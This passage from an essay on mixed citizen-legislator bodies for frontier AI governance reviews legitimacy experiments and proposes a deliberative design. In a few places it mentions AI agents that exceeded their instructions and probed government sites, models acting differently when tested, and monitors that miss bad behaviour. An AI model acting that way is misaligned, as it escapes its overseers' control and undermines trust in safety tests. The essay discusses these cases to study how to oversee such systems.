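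A German experiment tested the effect of membership more directly. In December 2020, Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022, *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*) showed 2,039 people a short video about citizen forums and some arguments about how to design them. Each person then chose between two imaginary forums in each of six pairs. The researchers varied nine features at random, including whether the members were citizens only or citizens and politicians. This method, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a forum.

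Respondents preferred forums that included politicians. They also preferred large groups, random selection and clear majorities. They were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to choose a forum if its decisions were binding than if it sent recommendations to elected officials. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger found that people in the United States, Ireland and Finland were similarly reluctant to give mini-publics power and autonomy.

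Two details make the German result less favourable to mixed bodies. First, people who spent longer than average on the comparisons were more likely to choose citizen-only forums. They may have been different kinds of people already, or including politicians might become less appealing after some thought. Second, people dissatisfied with politics were more open to citizen-only forums than satisfied people were, though most dissatisfied people had no strong preference. Adding politicians therefore seems mainly to reassure people who already trust the system.

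### Selection by lot

The public is less attached to sortition than its advocates are. *Designing deliberative democracy* (Pauli), a conjoint experiment on climate assemblies with 41,428 people in 23 countries, found that respondents preferred letting everyone who was willing take part. The Germans, by contrast, preferred random selection to self-selection. This may be because they had heard the arguments first, and because "self-selection" sounds less generous than letting everyone take part. *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public* (Pow), an experiment in Northern Ireland, varied how members were selected and who was eligible, and found no overall effect on perceived legitimacy.

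People seem to see a decision as less legitimate when the group involved is visibly unrepresentative. *Mini-publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* reports an experiment with 1,308 people in which involving a mini-public made a decision seem more legitimate. Even small biases in the mini-public's membership reduced that gain substantially, and larger ones could remove it. Wallonia's trouble replacing citizens who dropped out could therefore have reduced public acceptance of its committee, if the public had known about it.

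### Does acceptance depend on liking the result?

The wider public accepts such bodies' decisions to some extent. In the German experiment, respondents were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to choose a forum when its recommendation matched their own view. Each choice was between two forums, so this is roughly the difference between a 47 and a 53 per cent chance of being chosen. Only group size mattered as much. Pilet et al. (2023) found that support for mini-publics across 15 Western European countries also depended partly on whether people expected a result they would like.

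*Perception of the legitimacy of citizens assemblies in deeply divided places* found that people in Northern Ireland supported decision-making by a citizens' assembly even when they disagreed with its decision, though those with strong ideological views were less supportive. This is encouraging because a body whose decisions were accepted only by people who agreed with them would be of little use in a dispute.

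### What happens when a government ignores the advice?

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested this with 1,309 people in Ireland. They asked each person whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, then presented each with an invented decision that went against their answer.

Some respondents read that parliament had made the decision, and others that voters had made it in a referendum. The researchers also varied whether a citizens' assembly had given advice beforehand, and whether the final decision followed it. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision. The table gives the average scores implied by the published results.

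| Who decided | Citizens' assembly | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | None | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Advice followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Parliament | Advice overruled | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Referendum | None | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Advice followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Referendum | Advice overruled | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Across both kinds of decision, an assembly whose advice prevailed raised perceived fairness by almost a full point and acceptance by about 0.6 points. An assembly whose advice was overruled raised perceived fairness by less than half a point and had no clear effect on acceptance. Overruling an assembly therefore lost most of the benefit, but it did not leave people angrier than having no assembly. Whether politicians or voters overruled it made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers.

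The final decision went against everyone's view, so people whose assembly was overruled had read that it agreed with them. The others had read that a group of citizens had studied the plan and rejected their view. Part of the gap may come from people doubting their own opinion after an assembly rejected it.

The study also covers a single hypothetical decision, so it cannot show what happens when a government ignores one assembly after another, or when a parliament rejects the advice of a body that included its own members. The second case could look worse, since politicians would have asked for citizens' time and then used their own power to refuse the result.

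Graham (2026), in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, reports less favourable results for assemblies. Graham's experiment, with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues, compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice. Assemblies made a decision seem more legitimate than taking no advice at all, but experts and written consultations raised perceived legitimacy more. Advice of any kind raised it most among people who disliked the outcome, yet did not make them more willing to accept the decision. Germann and colleagues did find a gain in acceptance, perhaps because Irish people are familiar with assemblies or because the study covered a single, prominent issue.

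In the Irish experiment, a referendum had a larger effect than an assembly. Pauli's respondents also preferred a referendum on the recommendations to letting parliament use them or implementing them directly. People seem to value voting themselves more than having people like them in the assembly.

### What legislators think

Legislators are more willing to take advice from citizens than to share power with them. In the Belgian survey, 77 per cent of the 124 legislators opposed a chamber chosen by lot and 65 per cent opposed a mixed one. If the two chambers disagreed, 89 per cent wanted the elected chamber to prevail over one chosen by lot, and 75 per cent wanted it to prevail over a mixed one. But 48 per cent supported local citizen panels, which only advise, a slightly higher share than among citizens.

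Legislators' support for a mixed chamber varied a good deal by party. Twelve of the 14 Green legislators supported one. Jacquet and colleagues found support among 56 per cent of legislators from left-wing parties and 18 per cent of the others. Years in office made no clear difference. The party divide is awkward for anyone proposing a mixed body on AI, because other parties may see the idea as a project of the left. The Belgian figures are from 2017, before any deliberative committee had met, so experience may have changed some minds since.

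Elected representatives do want a seat in an advisory body. In *Which mini-publics do they favour?*, Ramis-Moyano, Lancha-Hernández and Pasadas-del-Amo (2025) ran a conjoint experiment in which 716 representatives from France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland chose one from each pair of mini-publics that a public authority might fund. Including politicians in a design made the representatives more than ten percentage points more likely to choose it. Making the results binding hardly affected their choices for local bodies, but made them less likely to choose a body at European level.

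These results are compatible with the Belgian ones, because a representative who opposes all mini-publics still had to pick one from each pair, and would presumably pick the one with politicians in it. The sample was mostly local councillors, and at most 7 per cent of those contacted responded, so people already interested in citizen participation may be overrepresented. Still, the results suggest that a parliament would agree to a mixed body more readily than to a citizen-only one. Whether that is a point in favour of mixed bodies depends on why legislators want to join them, which may be to listen or to monitor the conclusions.

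### The objection from Lafont and Urbinati

Surveys can show whether people would accept a body's decisions, but not whether they should. The political philosophers Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati argue that citizens should not have to accept decisions from a group chosen by lot.

Lafont argues that a good random draw gives a group that thinks much as the public does, but the members then spend weeks hearing evidence, which is the purpose of the exercise, and may end up with views that most people do not share. Everyone else has not heard this evidence, did not choose the members, cannot remove them and has no way of knowing whether the decision fits their own values and interests. Lafont calls accepting the decision under these conditions "blind deference" and considers it incompatible with self-government.

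Voters also defer to legislators, but they have some control over them. Parties publish programmes before an election, and voters can vote them out at the next one. Urbinati has long defended parties because they turn many separate demands into a programme that people can support or oppose. People on the losing side of an election can start campaigning for the next one, but those who disagree with a citizens' assembly have nobody to campaign against, because its members made no promises and the assembly has disbanded.

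The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who co-wrote the proposal for a global assembly on AI, replies that elections are not the only democratic way to choose representatives. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of serving, while elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. Landemore would also let the rest of the public follow an assembly's work and force a referendum on its decisions. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who also favours choosing representatives by lottery, argues that voters know too little about what legislators do to hold them to account, which leaves legislators open to capture by powerful interests.

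Mark Warren and John Gastil argue that because people cannot study every issue, it can be reasonable, within limits, to defer to a group of fellow citizens who have studied one and have nothing to gain from it, much as people trust a jury. Gastil's later work with Már shows that American voters do not yet have much of that trust, though this does not make the argument wrong.

Guerrero and Landemore are right that voters often have little control over legislators, but voters have even less over a body that dissolves after its final vote, because they cannot punish it for a bad decision. Landemore's referendum would restore control, and it fits what people in Pauli's study wanted. Adopting it would also mean accepting much of Lafont's point, because voters would then have the final say.

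The objection has much less force against a body that only advises. Jacquet and colleagues note that even scholars who firmly oppose giving such assemblies the power to decide would use them to inform the public or draw attention to neglected views. The objection applies again if a government promises in advance to adopt whatever the body recommends.

### Do elected members answer the objection?

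Including legislators makes such a body more accountable to voters only if voters can see what those legislators did. The Irish Convention voted by secret ballot, so voters could not reward or punish a politician for their vote on a particular recommendation. They could still hold the government and parliament to account for what they did with the recommendations, but they could have done that with a citizen-only body too.

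The legislators' public votes in Brussels do better, but only those votes count, so all the authority comes from the legislators. Voters would have just as much control if the citizens met alone and a parliamentary committee voted on their advice.

Mixing citizens and legislators could make it harder to know whom to blame for a bad decision. Suppose a committee like those in Brussels, with 45 citizens and 15 legislators, recommends letting a company release a powerful AI model. Thirty-five citizens and eight legislators vote in favour, parliament agrees, and the model then causes serious harm. Each of the eight legislators can tell critics that most of the citizens voted the same way. Voters cannot remove the citizens, and may hesitate to punish a legislator who listened to them. With a citizen-only assembly, it would be clearer that the citizens had advised and the legislators had decided.

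Another problem, Vandamme and colleagues point out, is that parties would have good reason to recruit the citizens in a mixed body with real power. If winning another seat takes 50,000 votes, it may be easier to win over a citizen who already has one. These citizens would then represent a party without having been elected to do so. Vandamme and colleagues expect less of this in a body with only a subordinate role.

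A parliament could reduce the confusion by publishing the citizens' totals separately, as Brussels does, and having the whole chamber hold a recorded vote on each major recommendation. Every legislator, including those who never sat on the committee, would then have a position to defend at the next election. Parliament would still benefit from having members who have heard the arguments, without the committee's vote being treated as its own.

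### What carries over to frontier AI?

None of these experiments asked about frontier AI. The preference for advice over binding power is the finding most likely to hold for AI, because it appeared in several countries and on several subjects. The loss of benefit when a government ignores an assembly probably applies too, so a government that expects to override a body on AI should not count on it to make an unpopular decision easier to accept.

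The public may be less receptive to such a body because its subject is frontier AI. The German respondents liked forums on cutting emissions and on foreign aid, but were less keen on forums about refugees and least keen on those about cryptocurrency. Goldberg and Bächtiger suggest that people may doubt whether ordinary citizens are qualified for a highly technical subject. If so, people should object less to a forum on how much risk to accept than to one on how to test a model.

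The effect of distrust is harder to predict. In constitutional reform, the alternative to an assembly is usually parliament, and in Germann and colleagues' study the gains from an assembly came mainly from people with little trust in politicians. On frontier AI, the alternative is often a company's own decision. People who distrust AI companies might welcome almost any public body, including a mixed one, but those who also distrust politicians might prefer citizens alone. Adding legislators could then put off some of the people an assembly is best at winning over. Experts did better than assemblies in Graham's study, but their advantage may be smaller when many of them work for the companies under discussion.

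Secrecy could also reduce public support for a body on AI. A clear majority in Pauli's study wanted deliberations to be open to the public, but members of an AI body might have to hear about security flaws in private. If members needed security clearance, people from some groups might be less likely to apply or to pass, and even a small bias in membership could reduce public acceptance. A body could limit the damage by hearing only the sensitive evidence in private and publishing a summary.

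An experiment like the Irish one could settle some of this before a parliament commits itself. Researchers could describe a decision on releasing an AI model and vary whether a company, a regulator or parliament made it. They could also vary whether a citizen-only assembly, a mixed body or neither gave advice, and whether the decision-maker followed or overruled any advice given. That makes 15 versions, compared with six in the Irish study. About 218 people read each Irish version, so the new study would need about 3,300 people for groups of the same size. It should include both supporters and opponents of the release, and give each of them the answer they don't want.

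## Which frontier AI questions could a mixed body decide credibly?

A mixed body could credibly advise on how much risk people should accept from frontier AI and on what a company must show before it goes ahead. It could not credibly judge whether a particular model had passed a test or manage an emergency. Its advice would become binding only if a parliament or government with power over the companies acted on it.

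Company leaders already make judgements about acceptable risk. Austin quotes Sam Altman explaining that OpenAI's approach to strict safety guardrails differs from Anthropic's because he thinks the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Whether Altman is right depends on how much people value the benefits and how much harm they will put up with, so no test result could prove it either way. Citizens and legislators who had studied the evidence would be at least as well placed to decide as one chief executive.

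### Sorting the decisions

The August 2026 essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values, including how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It would leave diagnosing technical incidents to specialists, because the work is urgent and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Officials would respond to emergencies, within limits an assembly helped set beforehand.

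Most of this applies equally to mixed bodies, except when they review the government's own conduct. If ministers had let a company release a model despite a warning, legislators from the governing party would be judging their own leaders, and the opposition would have a reason to find fault. A citizen-only assembly would be more credible in that case. A mixed body could still review a company's conduct once investigators had established what happened.

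The table applies the division to the main decisions about frontier AI.

| Decision | Mostly values or facts? | Time available | Confidential evidence | Role for a mixed body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk to accept, and who must prove safety | Values | Months | Little | Recommend an answer |
| Which test results count as too dangerous | Both | Months, with regular review | Some | Set the acceptable risk, while specialists design the tests |
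| Whether a model has passed | Facts | Days or weeks | Much | None |
| Whether to stop a dangerous training run | Both | Seconds to hours | Much | Agree triggers beforehand |
| When to resume after a pause | Both | Days | Much | Agree conditions beforehand |
| What evaluators may see and publish | Values, with security advice | Months | Little | Recommend rules |
| What caused an incident | Facts | Days or weeks | Much | None |
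| Whether a company behaved acceptably | Values, once the facts are known | Months | Some | Review and report |

Each of these decisions also requires someone with the legal power to carry it out. A regulator can order a company to stop a training run only if a law allows it, and a recommendation on evaluators' access has little effect if the company can ignore it. Legislators are most useful here because they can propose the necessary laws.

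### When facts and values overlap

Risk thresholds are the hardest case for this division. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Engineers can measure both, but how much unauthorised behaviour to tolerate in return for a more useful model is a value judgement, which OpenAI made alone.

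Even choosing the number of tests involves such a judgement. Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without exceeding its instructions. If its true rate of exceeding them were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 per cent. The testers could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent. But if users gave the model a million tasks a day, a rate just under 1 per cent would mean almost 10,000 unauthorised actions daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

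A specialist can do these calculations but cannot say which rate is low enough, because that depends on how much harm the actions would do and what is lost by waiting. The calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave differently when tested. Members would have to rely on specialists to judge whether those assumptions hold.

Members could deal with this by considering the question twice. They would first say which kinds of harm they could accept and at what rate, and specialists would then report what tests can show and how long the tests would take. If no test could show what the members wanted, they would have to choose between accepting weaker evidence and making the company wait. This takes longer than giving questions of value to one group and questions of fact to another, but it stops the people who design the tests from quietly setting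 the acceptable risk.

For catastrophic dangers, members could compare the harm a delay would cause with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a delay causes harm *C* and lowers the probability of a disaster with harm *H* by *p*, the delay is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. Members can judge how bad the delay is relative to the disaster, which is the ratio *C*/*H*, while experts estimate *p*. For example, if members consider losing control of AI 10,000 times as bad as a year's delay, they should delay for a year if doing so lowers the chance of losing control by more than 1 in 10,000.

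The experts need not agree for this to work. If one thinks the delay would lower the chance by 1 in 1,000 and another by 1 in 50, both estimates favour waiting. If the first expert thinks it is only 1 in 100,000, only the second expert's estimate favours waiting, and the members need a rule for who gets the benefit of the doubt. Disagreements this wide are realistic. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the odds that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Many other experts think the danger is far smaller.

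The best question to give a mixed body may be who gets the benefit of the doubt. The question matters a great deal, answering it requires little secret information, and the answer will stay useful as models change. The companies have not settled it. OpenAI proposed in late November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal did not specify the exact threshold or how a company would pass the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

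### Assemblies that cross borders

Landemore and Tang base their case for an independent global assembly on two linked races, one between AI companies and one between the United States and China. In both, each side fears losing to the other, and American companies and officials use the second race to argue against regulating the first. Landemore and Tang compare both races to the stag hunt from game theory. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat for days, but a hunter who expects the others to give up will settle for a hare.

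Suppose each of two sides gains 4 if both develop AI slowly, 3 if it races, whatever the other does, and nothing if it slows down alone. A side then does better on average by slowing down if it thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections and a witness that both sides trust could raise that estimate from 60 to 80 per cent, which would change the decision without forcing either side.

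A mixed body attached to one parliament could not be that witness, although its legislators could help to change their own country's law. But the case for an independent assembly is weaker if the race is not a stag hunt, because reassurance would not sway a government that would rather stay ahead than slow down together. In September President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and said the United States was leading China "by a lot, and we're going to keep it that way" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Legislators who had taken part in a mixed body might have a better chance of changing such a government's priorities than an assembly with no ties to the country's politics.

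A global assembly would include people from the many countries that have no frontier AI company but would share the consequences. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for sortition in AI governance, including a global assembly. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance.

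Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) proposes a more detailed plan in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI, which could produce a draft set of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their results to a global assembly, which the United Nations could convene. The slowest stage comes last because Landemore doubts there is time to begin with it.

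Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring. She says that influence would take decades to build. A mixed body could help write an enforceable law much sooner, but only for one country. The two designs are compatible, since a mixed body's conclusions could feed into the global process.

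### A council of 100, or an ordinary committee

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a citizen-only council for the United States with a narrower task. It would choose three AI constitutions, which are documents that set out the values and rules a company trains its models to follow. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions. The federal government would buy AI only from companies that trained their models on one of the three. Companies could refuse, but they would give up federal contracts.

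The council would have 100 members, chosen by lot for two years and briefed for three months before they started. That is far more preparation than the four full working days planned for the whole 5G deliberation in Brussels. A larger council is also less likely to miss a minority view. If 5 per cent of the population hold a view, a simple random draw of 100 citizens has about a 0.6 per cent chance of including none of them, compared with 10 per cent for a draw of 45. Choosing between finished texts is also easier than drafting one, although whoever screens the texts gains influence. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, would analyse the submissions and help to compile the training material, and industry experts would also contribute.

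Frazier leaves Congress out because so many Americans distrust it that a large share of the public would challenge its choices. Adding legislators could bring that distrust into the council. But a constitution covers how a model should behave, not whether a company should train it or how to contain it if it misbehaves. Condon describes OpenAI agents that went beyond their instructions, so good rules are not enough. A mixed body could deal with containment and rules on training, and its legislators could propose laws for companies that do not want federal contracts.

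An ordinary parliamentary committee with its own technical staff is the most practical alternative to a mixed body. It already exists, can meet at short notice, often has the power to summon witnesses, and can build up expertise over several years. It would usually be the better choice for checking whether a regulator is doing its job. But committees are not always fast, and the Irish parliament's hearings on AI lasted five months.

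A committee lacks people who can say how much risk they would accept without thinking about their party or the next election. A parliament could partly fill that gap by sending the committee a report from a citizen-only assembly. A mixed body also lets legislators hear citizens work through the trade-offs, though the legislators might dominate the discussion. Hearing citizens' reasoning seems most valuable on questions about risk and proof, where legislators have no special knowledge, and least valuable on the technical details of a bill.

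IAI's *We need to democratize AI* argues instead for a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests. Unlike a mixed body, a more representative board could act within hours and see everything the company knows, but it would control only one company.

### Deciding before the pause

The 5G committee deliberated for 37 days, from 29 April to 5 June 2021, and the whole process took 113 days from the Brussels parliament's vote to set up the committee. That is about ten times as long as OpenAI's pause, which lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

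A body whose members had already been selected and briefed could in theory fit four working days into an 11-day pause. It would still need the company's logs and specialists to explain them, and it would need to know about the pause. Condon reported the pause on September 26, which would have left the body about five days.

Long before a pause begins, the body could instead set the conditions for ending it. In September OpenAI set its own condition, that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and then decided for itself when it had met that condition. The company expects to pause again, so conditions agreed in advance would probably be used.

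The companies have begun to describe what such conditions might contain. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results.) OpenAI eventually aims to produce safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but admits that matching those industries' rigor will be hard.

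A mixed body could decide what such documents have to prove. For example, it could decide whether a company must explain why an incident happened before it resumes training, or only show that it cannot happen again. Requiring an explanation could keep training on hold for months if nobody finds the cause. Accepting containment alone would leave a model with an unexplained fault in use inside the company. Members could also decide whether a pause continues when an outside evaluator misses a deadline.

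Strict conditions for resuming training could discourage companies from pausing. If announcing a pause meant a company had to satisfy outsiders before resuming, it might fix the problem quietly while training continued. The conditions should therefore apply after certain incidents, such as a model breaking into an outside computer system, whether or not the company calls its response a pause. The law would also have to require companies to report those incidents.

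Conditions can go out of date as well. Frazier recommends rules about outcomes rather than about features of today's models, such as their number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns). A rule that a company must show it can detect and stop unauthorised internet access would probably last longer than one that names a particular design.

### Confidential evidence

Secrecy is less of a problem when a mixed body decides what risk is acceptable than when it diagnoses incidents. Members can decide how much proof a company should give the public without reading its security logs. But they may need some confidential evidence, such as how often current monitoring systems miss bad behaviour, to know whether their conditions are realistic.

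It would be better to give citizens and legislators the same confidential documents, even though some legislators already handle official secrets. If only the legislators saw a document, the citizens would depend on them, which could undo much of the effort to prevent domination. A legislator could end an argument by hinting at something the citizens were not allowed to know. If neither group could see a document, Parliament's own specialists could read it on behalf of all 60 members.

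Members would also need a rule for claims that a company refuses to support with evidence, and they could treat such claims as unproven. This would be unfair if the company could not release the evidence safely, so the company should be able to show it to parliament's specialists instead.

### Lobbying, and how long members should serve

A mixed body on AI would be a small and valuable target for lobbyists. Under the Brussels voting rule, a company could block a recommendation by persuading eight of the 15 legislators, and it would know their names from the start. The citizens would be harder to reach before the draw, because nobody would know who they would be, but anyone could identify them once public sessions began.

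Parliament could publish every contact between members and interested groups, ban gifts, and bar members from working for an AI company for some years afterwards. The employment ban is reasonable for legislators but harsh on a young software engineer selected by lot. It might be enough to require citizens to report job offers they receive during the process.

Members may use chatbots to study, which would also give AI companies a way to influence them that most lobbyists lack. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of people's values in 88 countries. Some of the models were more secular or individualist than any of those societies. A chatbot could therefore influence members even if its maker did not intend it to. Organisers could ask members to have staff check a chatbot's factual claims, but they could not enforce this when members study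 at home.

How long members serve affects both lobbying and expertise. Members of a one-off body leave before lobbyists get to know them well, but nobody remains to notice when the conditions it set go out of date. Frazier's two-year terms solve that problem but give lobbyists more time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on deliberation by randomly chosen groups, and calls for more attention to lasting democratic publics. Parties, unions and campaign groups remain active after an assembly disbands, and could press the government to keep its promises.

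A compromise would be a permanent procedure with changing members. Parliament could draw 30 new citizens each year and keep 15 from the year before, who would remember why the previous group made its decisions. The organisers should choose those 15 by lot from the citizens willing to stay, because otherwise the most enthusiastic or best-connected would remain.

### National rules for global companies

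What a national body could achieve depends heavily on the country. In the United States, Congress could pass laws on training as well as release, because several of the leading companies are based there. A parliament elsewhere could mostly just set conditions for selling or using a model in its own market. A large market gives it some influence, but a company could still train the model abroad and not release it in that country. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists moving activities to places with looser rules, known as jurisdictional arbitrage, among the main obstacles to governing AI democratically.

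In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training. The agreement would include verification because the parties do not trust each other.

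A mixed body could recommend that its country join such an agreement, and say what the public would give up for it. It could not negotiate the agreement or check another country's data centres. National rules could still be worth having first, because a government that already inspects its own companies can show other countries how it does so.

### A design for one body

Suppose a national parliament sets up a mixed body of 45 citizens and 15 legislators, with power over at least one frontier company or a large market. The citizens are chosen by lot. The legislators come from the standing committee responsible for technology, and the same 15 serve throughout. The body meets for ten full days over about ten weeks, more than twice the time planned for 5G but much less than Frazier's three-month briefing.

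The mixed body considers the question "How do we want to deal with AI models more capable than today's?" Under an accompanying note, members may choose any answer, from a ban to no new rules. They should cover who must prove safety and how strong the proof must be, what a company has to show before it resumes training after a serious incident, and what independent evaluators may see and publish. Members do not diagnose incidents or decide whether a particular model has passed its safety assessment.

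The body can summon company staff and documents within the country's jurisdiction. Parliament hires three technical specialists who can read unredacted reports and who answer to all the members. Members hear opposing experts before any vote and can call further witnesses. If a company gives no evidence for a claim, either publicly or to the specialists, members may treat the claim as unproven.

The citizens vote first, in secret, and the legislators then vote in public. A proposal becomes a joint recommendation if a majority of each group supports it, which means 23 citizens and eight legislators when everyone is present. If at least 30 of the 45 citizens support a proposal that the legislators reject, it still goes to parliament as a citizens' recommendation, along with the legislators' reasons. Only the citizens vote on questions about parliament's own powers, such as whether it or a regulator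 should be able to block a model.

The two-thirds requirement makes a proposal less likely to pass just because of who was randomly selected. If the public would split evenly after hearing the same evidence, a random group of 45 would give a proposal at least 30 votes only about 2 per cent of the time. This figure assumes that members vote independently, and the real chance could be higher because they influence each other. Still, a two-thirds vote is better evidence of wider support than a vote of 23 to 22.

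The government must answer each recommendation within four months and give reasons. The whole chamber then holds a recorded vote on the main recommendations. If the government misses the deadline, the chamber votes anyway on the body's own text. Parliament also asks the companies for a written answer and publishes any refusal. Once investigators have reported on a serious incident, the body's members return for a day to review whether the company met the conditions.

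| Feature | Basis |
|---|---|
| Three citizens for every legislator | Partly evidence: councillors did not shift citizens' views in Turku, but the ratio there was four to one and no national legislators took part |
| The same legislators throughout | Evidence from practice: changing attendance caused problems in Wallonia |
| Opposing experts before any vote | Some evidence, from one small Finnish experiment |
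| An open question | Some evidence, from a few small comparisons |
| Separate votes for citizens and legislators | Brussels uses them, but nobody has compared them with a single vote |
| The citizens' own route to parliament | Conjecture |
| Specialists with access to unredacted reports | Conjecture |
| Treating unsupported claims as unproven | Conjecture |
| A deadline with an automatic vote | Ireland's late answers show the need, but the automatic vote is conjecture |
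| Conditions for resuming, and a review after incidents | Conjecture |

Parliament could test the most speculative part, the members' conditions for resuming training, with little effort before adopting it. It could ask two teams of specialists to apply the conditions separately to OpenAI's September pause, using the company's records if it agreed to share them. If one team concluded that training could resume on October 1 and the other that it could not, the members would need to make the conditions clearer.
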